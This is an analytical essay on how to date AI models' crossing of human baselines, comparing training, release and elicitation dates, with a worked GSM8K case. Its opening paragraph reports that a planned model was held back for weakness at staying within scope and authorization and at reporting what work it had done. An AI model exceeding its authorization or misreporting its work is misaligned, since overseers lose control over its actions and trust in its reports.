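OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it held back the release, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last version available to the public.

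Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra was the first model able to pass some human baseline, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to do so. The training date would be no later than September, and the release date would be 17 November, at least seven weeks later. A record based on releases would list the crossing under GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6.1 Astra. If no released model could pass, the crossing would have no release date, as was the case in the summer of 2025 for the unreleased systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

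Averaging the gap over released models alone also distorts the result, because it leaves out the models that waited longest, including cancelled ones that will never come out. A better method keeps unreleased models in the data and records each one's gap as "more than" the time that has passed so far. Statisticians do the same for patients who are still alive at the end of a medical study.

The definition of release should count as outsiders only people who can use a model for their own purposes, not those who have access only to evaluate it. Otherwise, every external safety test would be a release, including tests of models that the developer later cancels. For example, METR, whose staff do not work for Anthropic, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its chart on 8 May. If METR's staff counted as outsiders, the model's release would have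 come no later than March.

Under its policy, METR sometimes tests models before they are public, and it publishes a result once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. The date of 8 May is therefore a publication date and cannot stand in for a release date. An analyst who counts restricted previews as releases needs the day the first outside organisation could use Mythos Preview. An analyst who requires general availability should leave the date blank unless Anthropic opened the model to everyone. The label "early" also indicates that METR may have tested different weights from those Anthropic's customers used.

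## The elicitation date

The *elicitation date* of a crossing is the first day on which someone used a permitted method to get a model to score above the human baseline on the test. That person may work for the developer, so the elicitation date can fall before the release date. It can also fall long after it.

Four events lead to an accepted result: someone invents a method, someone first applies it to the model on the test, someone publishes the score, and someone else confirms it. Suppose the human baseline is 70. A researcher thinks of a new prompt on 3 February and first tries it on the test on 20 March, when the model scores 72. She publishes the result on 11 May, and another team repeats the test on 2 September and gets 71. The elicitation date is 20 March, because the prompt was untested before then and the model had already passed by the time she published.

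Papers usually give a publication date but not the day of the run, so an analyst would have to write "by 11 May", 52 days after the run. The September result does not change the date, but it makes the March score more credible. If the other team had scored 60, the analyst would have to ask whether the model really passed in March.

### The later of two dates

A crossing needs both weights and a method, so nobody can show it before the later of the two exists. If a developer finishes the weights on day W and someone invents the method on day M, the elicitation date E for that pair obeys

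E ≥ max(W, M).

When the method is older, the weights set the limit, and a developer who tries a familiar prompt on a new model may see it pass on the day training ends. When the weights are older, they have to wait for the method. (The test and the human score must exist too. Nobody could show in 2020 that a model passed a test written in 2021.)

The earliest possible elicitation date is the first date when both a model and a method that gets it past the baseline exist. Suppose model A, finished in January 2021, passes only with a prompt that someone invents in June 2022, while model B, finished in October 2022, passes with an ordinary prompt. The earliest possible elicitation date is then June 2022, with model A. If nobody had invented the prompt until 2024, it would have been October 2022, with model B. The training date is January 2021 in both cases, so the lag is at least 17 months in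 the first and at least 21 in the second. A missing method can therefore delay a crossing only until someone trains a model that does not need it.

### Who first got a model to write out its steps

Chain-of-thought prompting is an example of a method that is hard to date. Wei and colleagues published it in January 2022, but they trace the use of intermediate steps in ordinary language to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to solve mathematical word problems that way. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues wrote a larger set of worked problems and used it to fine-tune a language model. Both projects are early evidence that writing out steps helps, but because their models learned the steps through training, they can't be used to date a method for getting more from existing weights.

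In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, on tasks from long addition to working out what a computer program does. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), credits them with proposing the scratchpad "through supervised training", but they also report success "even in the few-shot regime", meaning with only a few solved examples in the prompt. If that counts as chain-of-thought prompting, the method was in print by December 2021. The survey treats the two as different because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse, while a chain of thought just continues from step to step. The date of invention depends partly on how broadly an analyst defines the method.

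Reynolds and McDonell had published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* in February 2021, using GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had presented in May 2020. They pointed out that a model that must give its answer in the first token has to do all the work in a single pass through the network. They suspected that this was partly why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of a broad knowledge test. They proposed following the question with a general phrase, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps".

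They also found a way to end the reasoning automatically. After each new token, they measured how likely GPT-3 was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is", and they inserted those words when the likelihood peaked. They published no test scores for prompts of this kind, so the paper is good evidence of when the idea appeared but no evidence of when a model passed a human baseline. In one of their printed examples, GPT-3 was asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x·x, wrote out its steps and answered 27 instead of 81.

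Reynolds and McDonell did not claim to be first either. They credit GPT-3 users who had broken problems into steps in 2020, among them Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson describes getting the model to add up a list of numbers inside AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. He first had the model name the steps for doing the sum. Then he ran two copies, one to pick out the first number and one to keep the running total. The model made mistakes with larger sums, and in the full run he twice had to ask again when he got no answer.

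Gwern Branwen, who was collecting demonstrations of GPT-3 at the time, dates the discovery to July 2020. In *NN Inner Monologue* he writes that academic groups later "rediscovered" it under names such as scratchpad and chain of thought. Branwen is not a neutral witness, because he took part in those early discussions, but the references in Reynolds and McDonell's paper support the year, though not the month. These users may not have been the first. Reynolds and McDonell explain that they could not compile all such techniques, which people shared mainly on blogs and social media.

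The 2020 conversations would also make poor evidence of a crossing, because a person chose each question after reading the last answer. If that person steered the model away from every mistake, the answers would partly reflect the person's ability. One reader of Robertson's post predicted that the most widely shared examples would be those where it is hardest to see how much work the human is doing.

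Wei and colleagues measured how well a model answered questions with worked examples in its prompt and no person steering it. They wrote eight examples and used the same eight on four sets of mathematical word problems (a fifth set was multiple-choice and got its own examples). They then compared the model's score with its score under standard prompting. They did this for several models of different sizes, and for questions about common sense as well as arithmetic.

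One of those tests, which included a human score, required the model to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as one that puts a soccer player in an American football game. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 95.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, against 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. Unlike the 2020 conversations, this result is a crossing with a named model, method and test, although the human baseline is weak if it comes from only one enthusiast.

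The length of the delay before the discovery varies widely depending on which of these events marks its end. Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* puts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper on chain-of-thought prompting, though May 2020 to January 2022 is nearer 20. Matuschak concludes that a model already in public use was far more capable than anyone had thought, and that developers may be unable to evaluate a model reliably before release. If Branwen is right about July 2020, some users had noticed the effect about two months after the GPT-3 paper.

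Another weakness of Matuschak's comparison is that Wei and colleagues' GPT-3 scores may not hold for the weights of May 2020. They presume that the GPT-3 models they tested were InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

### Effort and luck

Someone has to think to ask for the steps. Branwen speculates that models do not write them out by default because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn to imitate. Finding the right wording can also take persistence. In a comment under Robertson's post, apparently his own, the commenter recalls nearly giving up several times over the prompts. A reader who pasted a similar question into the game was told to call a function named "recursive_sum()", which did not solve the problem.

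Wei and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on who writes the prompt. In their coin-flip task, the question names some people who flip a coin and others who leave it alone, and asks whether the coin is still heads up. Three of the researchers independently wrote out the steps for the same examples. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 99.6% with one researcher's steps and 71.4% with another's. Standard prompting gave 50.0%, no better than guessing. If the human baseline were 90%, the model would have passed it with the first researcher's prompt but not with the second's.

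The contrast was greater on another task, reversing a list of five items. Two authors tried their best and could not write a chain of thought that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who tries has a one-in-three chance of finding a working prompt. Two people would both fail 44% of the time, and five would all fail 13% of the time. If a laboratory puts two people on such a task and both fail, that is only weak evidence that the model can't do it.

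Wei and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reordering the examples in a prompt could take GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on a test of judging whether film reviews are favourable. Gains also did not always carry over from one model to another. On two sets of common-sense questions, chain-of-thought prompting helped Google's models but not GPT-3. At the time, MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* said that designing such prompts "feels more like art than science".

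The arithmetic results varied much less. All three authors' examples beat standard prompting by a large margin, and so did examples by paid crowd workers with no background in machine learning. When several people's prompts give roughly the same score, the date probably depended less on luck, and a score below the baseline is better evidence that the model cannot pass with that type of prompt.

Better weights can also make luck in finding a prompt unimportant. The larger PaLM solved the coin-flip task with standard prompting, so it would have passed a human baseline on that task even if no one had found good steps to put in LaMDA's prompt. Missing the prompt would have delayed the result by the time between the two models.

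### The date on a preprint

AI researchers usually publish their papers first as preprints, which they put online without waiting for peer review. The main preprint server gives each paper a number that begins with the year and month of its first version. The authors can revise the paper for years, adding models and scores, but the number stays the same. Someone who takes a score from the latest version and the date from the number may date the crossing too early.

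The chain-of-thought paper has this problem. Its arXiv number indicates January 2022, but one revision cites papers from March and May of that year, so at least part of the text must be later. The final version includes results for OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and Google's UL2, neither of which appears in the third version. The citation "Wei et al., 2022" doesn't show these differences.

Suppose the human baseline is 70. The first version of a paper, in January, reports a score of 55, and a revision in June adds a new model that scores 75. The crossing's publication date is June, although the paper's number still indicates January. The analyst should use the date of the earliest version that contains the score. The rule about the later of two dates offers a quick check, because if the developer finished the new model in April, nobody can have published its score in January.

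### When others try to confirm a score

Confirming that a model passed the baseline requires access to the same weights. Wei and colleagues tested Google and OpenAI models but describe only the GPT-3 results as fully reproducible. An outsider who doubted a LaMDA score could only have tried the method on another model, which could confirm that the method works but not that LaMDA passed.

Access through an API may not be enough either. Reynolds and McDonell tried to reproduce some of OpenAI's reported GPT-3 scores for French-to-English translation. The table gives their results for a model they took to be the 13-billion-parameter version. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better).

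| Prompt | OpenAI's score | Reynolds and McDonell's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no solved example | 22.4 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, one solved example | 31.4 | 24.1 |
| Language names and colons, no solved example | not tested | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, one solved example | not tested | 27.6 |

If the human baseline were 30, OpenAI's one-example score would pass, but the attempt to reproduce it would fall almost six points short. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI may have changed its API in the meantime or used settings they did not know about. They had also inferred the model's size, because OpenAI did not publish it. When an attempt to confirm a score fails like this, it is unclear whether the first score was wrong or the second team tested something else.

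Their own prompt, little more than the names of the two languages, would pass with a score of 33.3. That would confirm that a GPT-3 model can exceed the baseline, but with a different method and at a later date. If the analyst rejects OpenAI's score, the recorded crossing moves to 2021. A record of an elicitation date should therefore name the exact method, especially since two harnesses can give the same model different scores on the same day.

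### Private discoveries

A developer may find a prompt that lifts its model above a human baseline and tell nobody, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors or because the test was a side project. A user may do the same without knowing that a baseline exists. The crossing then has an elicitation date, but the public cannot know it. Even published discoveries can lack a date. Wei and colleagues, for example, mention the successful list-reversal prompt as a preliminary experiment and do not say when they ran it.

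Public sources can only narrow the date to a range. Suppose a developer finished a model on 1 April, someone else published a new prompting method on 1 August, and a paper on 1 October reported that the model passes the baseline with it. The evidence places the crossing only between 1 April and 1 October, because the developer could have found the same method in April and kept it secret. Under the rule, the crossing cannot be earlier than the method's invention, but it can be earlier than its publication.

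A developer might later reveal that its system had passed the baseline in May. Before moving the date, an analyst should ask for the same evidence a published score would need: the exact weights, the test, the method, the result and a dated log of the run. A recollection that "we had this working last spring" is not enough, because people may remember a promising conversation as a test result.

If the score is sound, secrecy can only make the recorded elicitation date too late. The recorded lag from training to elicitation can still be too short, because the recorded training date may also be too late. A retro-test may show that older weights could have passed. If the elicitation date is three months too late and the training date five months too late, the recorded lag is two months too short.

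## How the choice of date changes traversal times

Suppose developers finished the first weights able to pass the entry threshold at time t₁, and the first able to pass the exit threshold at t₂. By training date, the traversal time is t₂ − t₁. An analyst who uses release or elicitation dates instead adds a lag to each end, which moves the entry crossing to t₁ + L₁ and the exit crossing to t₂ + L₂. The traversal time becomes

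(t₂ + L₂) − (t₁ + L₁) = (t₂ − t₁) + L₂ − L₁.

The traversal time under the chosen date equals the traversal time by training date, plus the lag at exit, minus the lag at entry. If both lags are two years, they cancel and the traversal time stays the same. If the entry lag is six months and the exit lag is one month, the traversal time is five months shorter.

An analyst therefore needs only the difference between the lags, which helps because developers rarely publish training dates. If there is good reason to think that two models were released about equally long after training, their release dates give approximately the right traversal time, even if the length of the lag is unknown. Neither lag can be negative, since nobody can release or test weights that do not exist yet, so the choice of date cannot shift a traversal time by more than the longer of the two lags.

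### An example in months

In this invented example, users took eight months after the entry model's release to find a prompt that got it past the lower threshold. They already knew the prompt when the exit model came out, and used it to get that model past the upper threshold on the day of release.

| Crossing | Training date | Release date | Elicitation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | month 0 | month 6 | month 14 |
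| Exit | month 24 | month 27 | month 27 |

The traversal time is 24 months by training date, 21 by release date (24 + 3 − 6) and 13 by elicitation date (24 + 3 − 14). Using the elicitation date instead of the training date nearly halves the traversal time, although the weights are the same in all three cases.

Dating by elicitation can also lengthen the traversal. Suppose the elicitation lag is 3 months at entry and 14 at exit. The elicitation dates are then months 3 and 38, and the traversal takes 35 months. This could happen with a method that helps only large models, as chain-of-thought prompting did. A small model passes the lower threshold with an ordinary prompt. A larger model finished two years later could pass the upper threshold, but only with a prompt that nobody has found yet.

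All of these figures use the same kind of date at both ends. The next table uses the original dates and shows how the figures change when the two ends use different kinds of date.

| Date used at entry | Exit by training date | Exit by release date | Exit by elicitation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (month 0) | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| Release (month 6) | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Elicitation (month 14) | 10 | 13 | 13 |

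Measuring from training at entry to elicitation at exit gives 27 months, because it adds the exit lag without subtracting the entry lag. Measuring from elicitation at entry to training at exit gives 10 months, because it subtracts the entry lag without adding the exit lag. Mixing dates changes the result even when the lags are equal. If both elicitation lags were 14 months, using either date consistently would give 24 months, but mixing the two would give 38 or 10.

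Analysts can easily mix different kinds of date by accident, for example by taking the entry date from a paper that reports a score and the exit date from a company's launch page. Using Epoch AI's "publication date" can also mix them, because it covers several kinds of event.

Mixing types of date sometimes gives an obviously wrong result. If the exit weights had been ready in month 10, measuring from elicitation at entry to training at exit would give a traversal time of minus 4 months. Consistent dates can't give a negative time, because any score above the upper threshold is also above the lower one. Most mixed dates, however, give a positive number that looks reasonable.

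### When one method passes both thresholds

Suppose the thresholds are 40 and 60. Model A, finished in month 0, scores 30 with ordinary prompts, and model B, finished in month 24, scores 38. In month 30, model B scores 65 with a new prompt. No model had passed the lower threshold before, so both crossings have the same elicitation date and the traversal time is zero.

If model A would have scored 45 with the new prompt, the traversal time by training date is 24 months. The entry lag is 30 months and the exit lag is 6, so the traversal time by first elicitation is 24 + 6 − 30 = 0. Observers saw AI go from below the human range to above it in one day, although developers took two years to get from weights that could pass the lower threshold to weights that could pass the upper one.

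Those two years will not appear in the record until someone runs the new prompt on model A. Before that, model B is the only model known to pass either threshold, so the recorded training date for both thresholds is month 24 and the traversal time by training date is also zero. A retro-test of model A moves the entry training date back to month 0. The elicitation dates stay the same, because no later test can change when someone first saw a passing score.

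The elicitation method may depend on a newer model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones without changing their weights.

On tests of whether a model can track what different characters believe, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 in accuracy from a scaffold it wrote for itself, and more from scaffolds written by stronger models. If the stronger model is also newer, nobody could have got that score from the old weights until the newer model existed, so the entry lag can be years long. The techniques most associated with high scores included moving predictable parts of the problem into code, so some of the ability may come from the model that wrote the code. An analyst would have to decide whether to permit such scaffolds.

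### What happens to a trend

If every model in a series is released five months after training, a trend plotted by release date has the same slope as one plotted by training date but is shifted five months later. If the lag between training and release grows or shrinks over the series, the slope changes.

Suppose developers finish training a series of models over 36 months, and the wait before release shrinks steadily from 7 months for the first model to 2 months for the last. The releases run from month 7 to month 38, a span of 31 months, so progress looks 16% faster by release date than by training date (36/31 ≈ 1.16). If ability doubled every 6 months by training date, it would seem to double every 5.2 months by release date. If the wait grew from 2 months to 7 instead, the releases would span 41 months and progress would look 12% slower.

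The same change in lag matters less in a longer series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for a series that starts in 2019 and uses release dates. If the lag had shrunk by five months over six years of releases, the training dates would cover 77 months instead of 72, and the doubling time by training date would be about 210 days.

A shorter trend is more sensitive to the choice of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan machine-learning experiments, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code and ran them. Its *compute multiplier* is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed, so a model with a multiplier of 2 needed half as much as the expert. When models are dated by general availability, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until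 December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that.

The faster period covers less than ten months of releases. If the delay between training and release had shrunk by two months during that time, the training dates would cover about twelve months and the doubling time would be 3.6 months. That is well inside the 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

However, a changing lag could not explain the whole acceleration. At the new pace, there are about 3.3 doublings in ten months, which would have taken 47 months at the old pace. To account for that difference, the lag would have had to shrink by 37 months, about five times the gap between GPT-4's training and its release.

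### How large the shifts could be

A missing method can delay a crossing only for about as long as ordinary progress takes to produce the same gain. To estimate that time, an analyst has to compare the method's gain with the gain from more training.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the ratio C′/C, where C is the amount of computation, or *compute*, used to train a model that is then scored with the method, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the method would need to get the same score. A gain of 5 means that the method raises the score as much as training with five times the compute.

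They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model with a method did better than a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the method's gain. For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on GSM8K more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the compute ratio equals the size ratio, about 9. When there was no suitable pair, they sometimes estimated the gain from a fitted curve of score against compute.

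Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Many involve fine-tuning, which creates new weights and so affects the training date. The table lists some that don't change the answering model's weights. Its last column assumes training compute grows fivefold each year.

| Method | Test | Gain | Extra cost of each answer | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
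| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 | 5 to 50 times | over 2.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | about 9 | up to 10 times | about 1.4 |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions | HumanEval (programming) | over 10 | about 80 times | over 1.4 |
| A million samples instead of a thousand | AlphaCode's programming problems | over 100 | 1,000 times | over 2.8 |

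To convert a gain G into years, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor g:

years = ln G / ln g.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals 1.0 year of compute growth and a gain of 20 equals 1.9 years. If a method is missing at only one of the two thresholds, a 24-month traversal could become anything from 12 to 36 months with a gain of 5, or from about 2 to 46 months with a gain of 20. If the method is missing for the same length of time at both thresholds, the traversal time doesn't change.

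This conversion assumes that compute grows steadily, that models improve only through more compute, and that the method is equally useful at every scale. None of these assumptions is quite true. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Estimates of the growth rate also differ. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends 4 to 5 times a year, while *METR time horizons now 10x/year* cites an estimate of 3 to 4 times.

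Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this improvement, from just under threefold to fourfold a year. A threefold improvement combined with fivefold compute growth is equivalent to 15 times more compute each year, so ordinary progress would catch up with a method much sooner.

| Yearly growth | Gain of 5 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 20 |
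|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 times | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 times | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 15 times | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

The improvement could be faster still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. If we combine that median with fivefold yearly growth in compute, a gain of 5 would equal only about five months of progress and a gain of 20 about nine. But the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there were few models to compare.

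The gains are uncertain as well. Davidson and colleagues warn that PaLM's largest version had too little training for its size, which makes chain-of-thought prompting look more valuable than it was. With another family of models and different, mostly less mathematical tests, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2, excluding one test on which the larger model did worse than the smaller one. At fivefold growth a year, those gains equal about one to five months, compared with 16 months for the GSM8K figure.

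A huge gain may also just mean that extra compute hardly helps on a particular test. One of their fitted curves gives a gain of 1,200,000 on MATH for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, which would be worth almost nine years. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that when an improvement depends on scale, its measured gain can seem to grow over time because researchers measure it on larger models.

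### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the compute-equivalent gain of early reasoning models at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, so the gain comes from both new weights and longer thinking. A comparison of Claude models suggests that the two contribute about equally. If each contributes a factor of about 3.2, longer thinking alone is worth almost nine months at fivefold annual growth. A crossing could have been delayed by that long if nobody had thought to let the model think for longer. In practice, developers trained the models to think for longer, so they had no reason to discover the benefit late.

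Other studies have found smaller effects. METR (2024) gave 195 tasks, many of them in programming and research, to several versions of GPT-4. With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% and the June 2023 version on 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model to choose among possible actions, which raised the rate to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training rather than METR's work on fixed weights. However, METR had tried only some of the available techniques and expected substantial room for improvement.

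Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. It multiplied the model's efficiency in using experiments (not a compute-equivalent gain in training) by 1.38, which they equate to 1.4 months of progress at the current pace. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped. At the pace before December 2025, the same improvement would have been worth six and a half months. Lacking a method like this scaffold therefore delays a crossing by less time when models improve quickly.

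For a recent model with good post-training, a shift of a few months therefore seems more likely than one of two years. But faster progress also shortens the traversal, so a few months can still be a large part of it.

### Comparing language models with game programs

The choice of date becomes a bigger problem when an analyst compares traversals from different periods. One date can usually stand for both training and elicitation of a game program, but for a language model the analyst may have only a release date or the date of a paper that tried a new prompt.

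Computers' traversal in chess took 49 years. That is about 45 times as long as the invented language-model traversal if the latter took 13 months, 25 times as long if it took 24 months, and 17 times as long if it took 35 months. The language model is far faster than the chess computers in every case. But the ImageNet traversal took only 3 years, so the language model could be almost three times as fast as that or barely faster.

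The bias could go either way, but there is a reason to expect it to make language models look too fast. When an elicitation method is new, weights that can pass the lower threshold may have existed long before anyone tried the method on them. By the time a model can pass the upper threshold, testers know the method and try it at once. Because the lag is longer at the lower threshold than at the upper one, dating by elicitation shortens the traversal. Game programs had no comparable lag. A shrinking gap between training and release would likewise shorten traversals dated by release.

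Using training dates for the language model removes this bias if retrospective tests have found the earliest weights that could pass. If the tests have missed older weights that could pass the lower threshold, the traversal will still look too short. For the oldest games, uncertainty about the start date, such as Grace's open-ended entry date for Go, can matter more than any of these lags.

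## Grade-school mathematics as a worked case

In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, along with a score for children. Within six months a language model had scored higher than the children, and within eighteen months another had passed 90%. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency during the same period, so the case shows how much the choice of date matters when models and methods both change quickly.

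### The test and the children's score

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write the test's problems instead of collecting them from the web (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They set aside about 1,000 problems for testing and 7,500 for training. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

In one of the three examples that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people have 3 sodas each, two have 4 and one has 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 cans, which leaves 14. The solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the number drunk and gives 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, which is too few to matter for scores near 60% but does matter for scores near 100%.

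The human baseline is weak. According to OpenAI, a "small sample" of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test drawn from the dataset. The company does not give the number of children or problems. If ten children had answered ten problems each, the standard error would be about 5 points even if all ten were equally able, so another group could easily have scored 52% or 68%. The age range also spans several school years.

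OpenAI's own system scored 55% on the children's problems. Cobbe and colleagues built it in three steps:

- They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the training problems, so that it wrote out worked solutions.
- They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one by its final answer.
- They used the marked solutions to train a second network, the *verifier*, to estimate whether a solution is correct.

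On a new problem the system writes 100 solutions and returns the one the verifier rates highest. A calculator does the sums.

Fine-tuning without the verifier reached only about 33%. Extending the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. Models got close to 80% the next year without a comparable increase in size.

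### Scores under three methods

The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and the other three are OpenAI models. None of the five had special training for this test.

| Model | Standard prompting | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 6.3 | 14.8 | not tested | Wei and colleagues |
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | not tested | 17.1 | 27.7 | Wang and colleagues |
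| code-davinci-001 | not tested | 14.6 | 23.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 | not tested | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 | not tested | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | not tested | 56.5 | 74.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 | not tested | Wei and colleagues |
| code-davinci-002 | not tested | 60.1 | 78.0 | Wang and colleagues |

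With standard prompting, every model scored below 20%, and code-davinci-002 scored barely higher than PaLM or text-davinci-002, so nobody could have predicted from those scores that it would beat the children.

However, the new methods left the older models far below 60%. Self-consistency raised LaMDA only to 27.7% and code-davinci-001 to 23.4%. LaMDA's mistakes suggest that a better method would have had trouble closing the gap. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a slip in arithmetic, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. Fixing every such slip and nothing else would have raised LaMDA's score from 14.8% to about 54%, still below the children's score. The sample of 50 leaves an error of about 6 points either way, so this is not proof, but it makes it unlikely that any prompt could have brought LaMDA up to the children's level.

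The two papers also report different scores for code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting, 60.1% and 63.1%, although both teams used the same eight worked examples. On a test of this size, the lower score beats the children by one or two problems. If the children had scored 62%, only one paper would show a crossing. OpenAI may have altered the engine between the two tests, or the teams' scripts may have extracted the answers differently. LaMDA's scores differ by a similar amount, 14.8% against 17.1%.

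With self-consistency, code-davinci-002 scores 78.0%, well above the children's baseline, so these weights can clearly pass it. It is unclear whether the model had already passed the baseline with chain-of-thought prompting alone or did so only with self-consistency's majority vote.

### Three dates for passing the children

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it solved 58% of the GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought prompting, which they said "approaches" the children's 60%. In the 6 April version of Wei and colleagues' preprint, PaLM scores 58.1% with an external calculator and 56.5% without one. In a version of Wang and colleagues' preprint posted the same day, PaLM scores 74.4% with self-consistency, the earliest known score above 60%.

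The elicitation date therefore falls between October 2021, when the test came out, and 6 April 2022. The 74.4% figure is an average over ten runs with 40 attempts per problem, and the paper covers eight other tests. That work would have taken time, so Google researchers had probably seen PaLM pass before the company announced a score of 58%.

Google announced PaLM without giving the public access to it, so PaLM had an elicitation date but no release date at that point. The release date comes from a different model, code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already made available through its API. In its announcement, OpenAI described code-davinci-002 as one of two new engines that can insert text into an existing document, and did not mention mathematics. Analytics India Magazine dates the announcement to 15 March 2022.

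From that day, an outside user could have beaten the children's score by giving the new engine a chain-of-thought prompt, a method published in January. If someone did so and kept a log, the elicitation date would move to March. The two Google papers added their scores for code-davinci-002 only in later revisions.

The evidence gives only a range for the training date. A poster who appears to speak for OpenAI, replying under the company's forum announcement *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, writes that text-davinci-002 learned from data "as recent as June 2021". OpenAI made that engine by further training code-davinci-002. A copy of the company's model table, *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), also gives June 2021 for code-davinci-002. OpenAI therefore probably finished code-davinci-002 between July 2021 and the middle of March 2022. Google finished PaLM by 4 April 2022,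 and if it did so before OpenAI finished code-davinci-002, the training date is PaLM's. Either way, the date is no later than 15 March 2022.

| Kind of date | First crossing of 60% | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | probably July 2021 to 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002, unless Google finished PaLM first |
| Release | 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 |
| Elicitation | by 6 April 2022 | PaLM |

The release date and the first published score are 22 days apart, but the time between training and release could be anything from a few days to eight and a half months. If OpenAI finished code-davinci-002 in the summer of 2021, weights that could beat the children existed before anyone had published the test or the children's score.

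These dates are more reliable than the baseline, because a somewhat different score would barely change them. If another group of children had scored 70%, PaLM and code-davinci-002 would still have passed with self-consistency, and all three entries in the table would stay the same. If the children had scored 57%, the first report of a crossing would have come two days earlier, in Google's announcement of 4 April. The date would change by months only if the children had scored below about 55%, because OpenAI's fine-tuned system would then have beaten them on the day the test came out.

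### From 25% to 60%

An analyst needs a lower mark to time an interval, but GSM8K has no lower human score. The analyst can use 25% instead, though it does not represent the performance of any group of people. The figures that follow include only models that used prompting or sampling, without fine-tuning on GSM8K.

By release date, the interval between passing 25% and passing 60% is zero. OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which scores 46.9%, and code-davinci-002, which scores 63.1%, on the same day. An earlier engine, code-davinci-001, reached 23.4% with self-consistency, and as far as the known scores show, no public model had passed 25% before that day. This result is fragile, because a slightly better method might add the missing 1.6 points to code-davinci-001 and move the entry date back to that engine's release.

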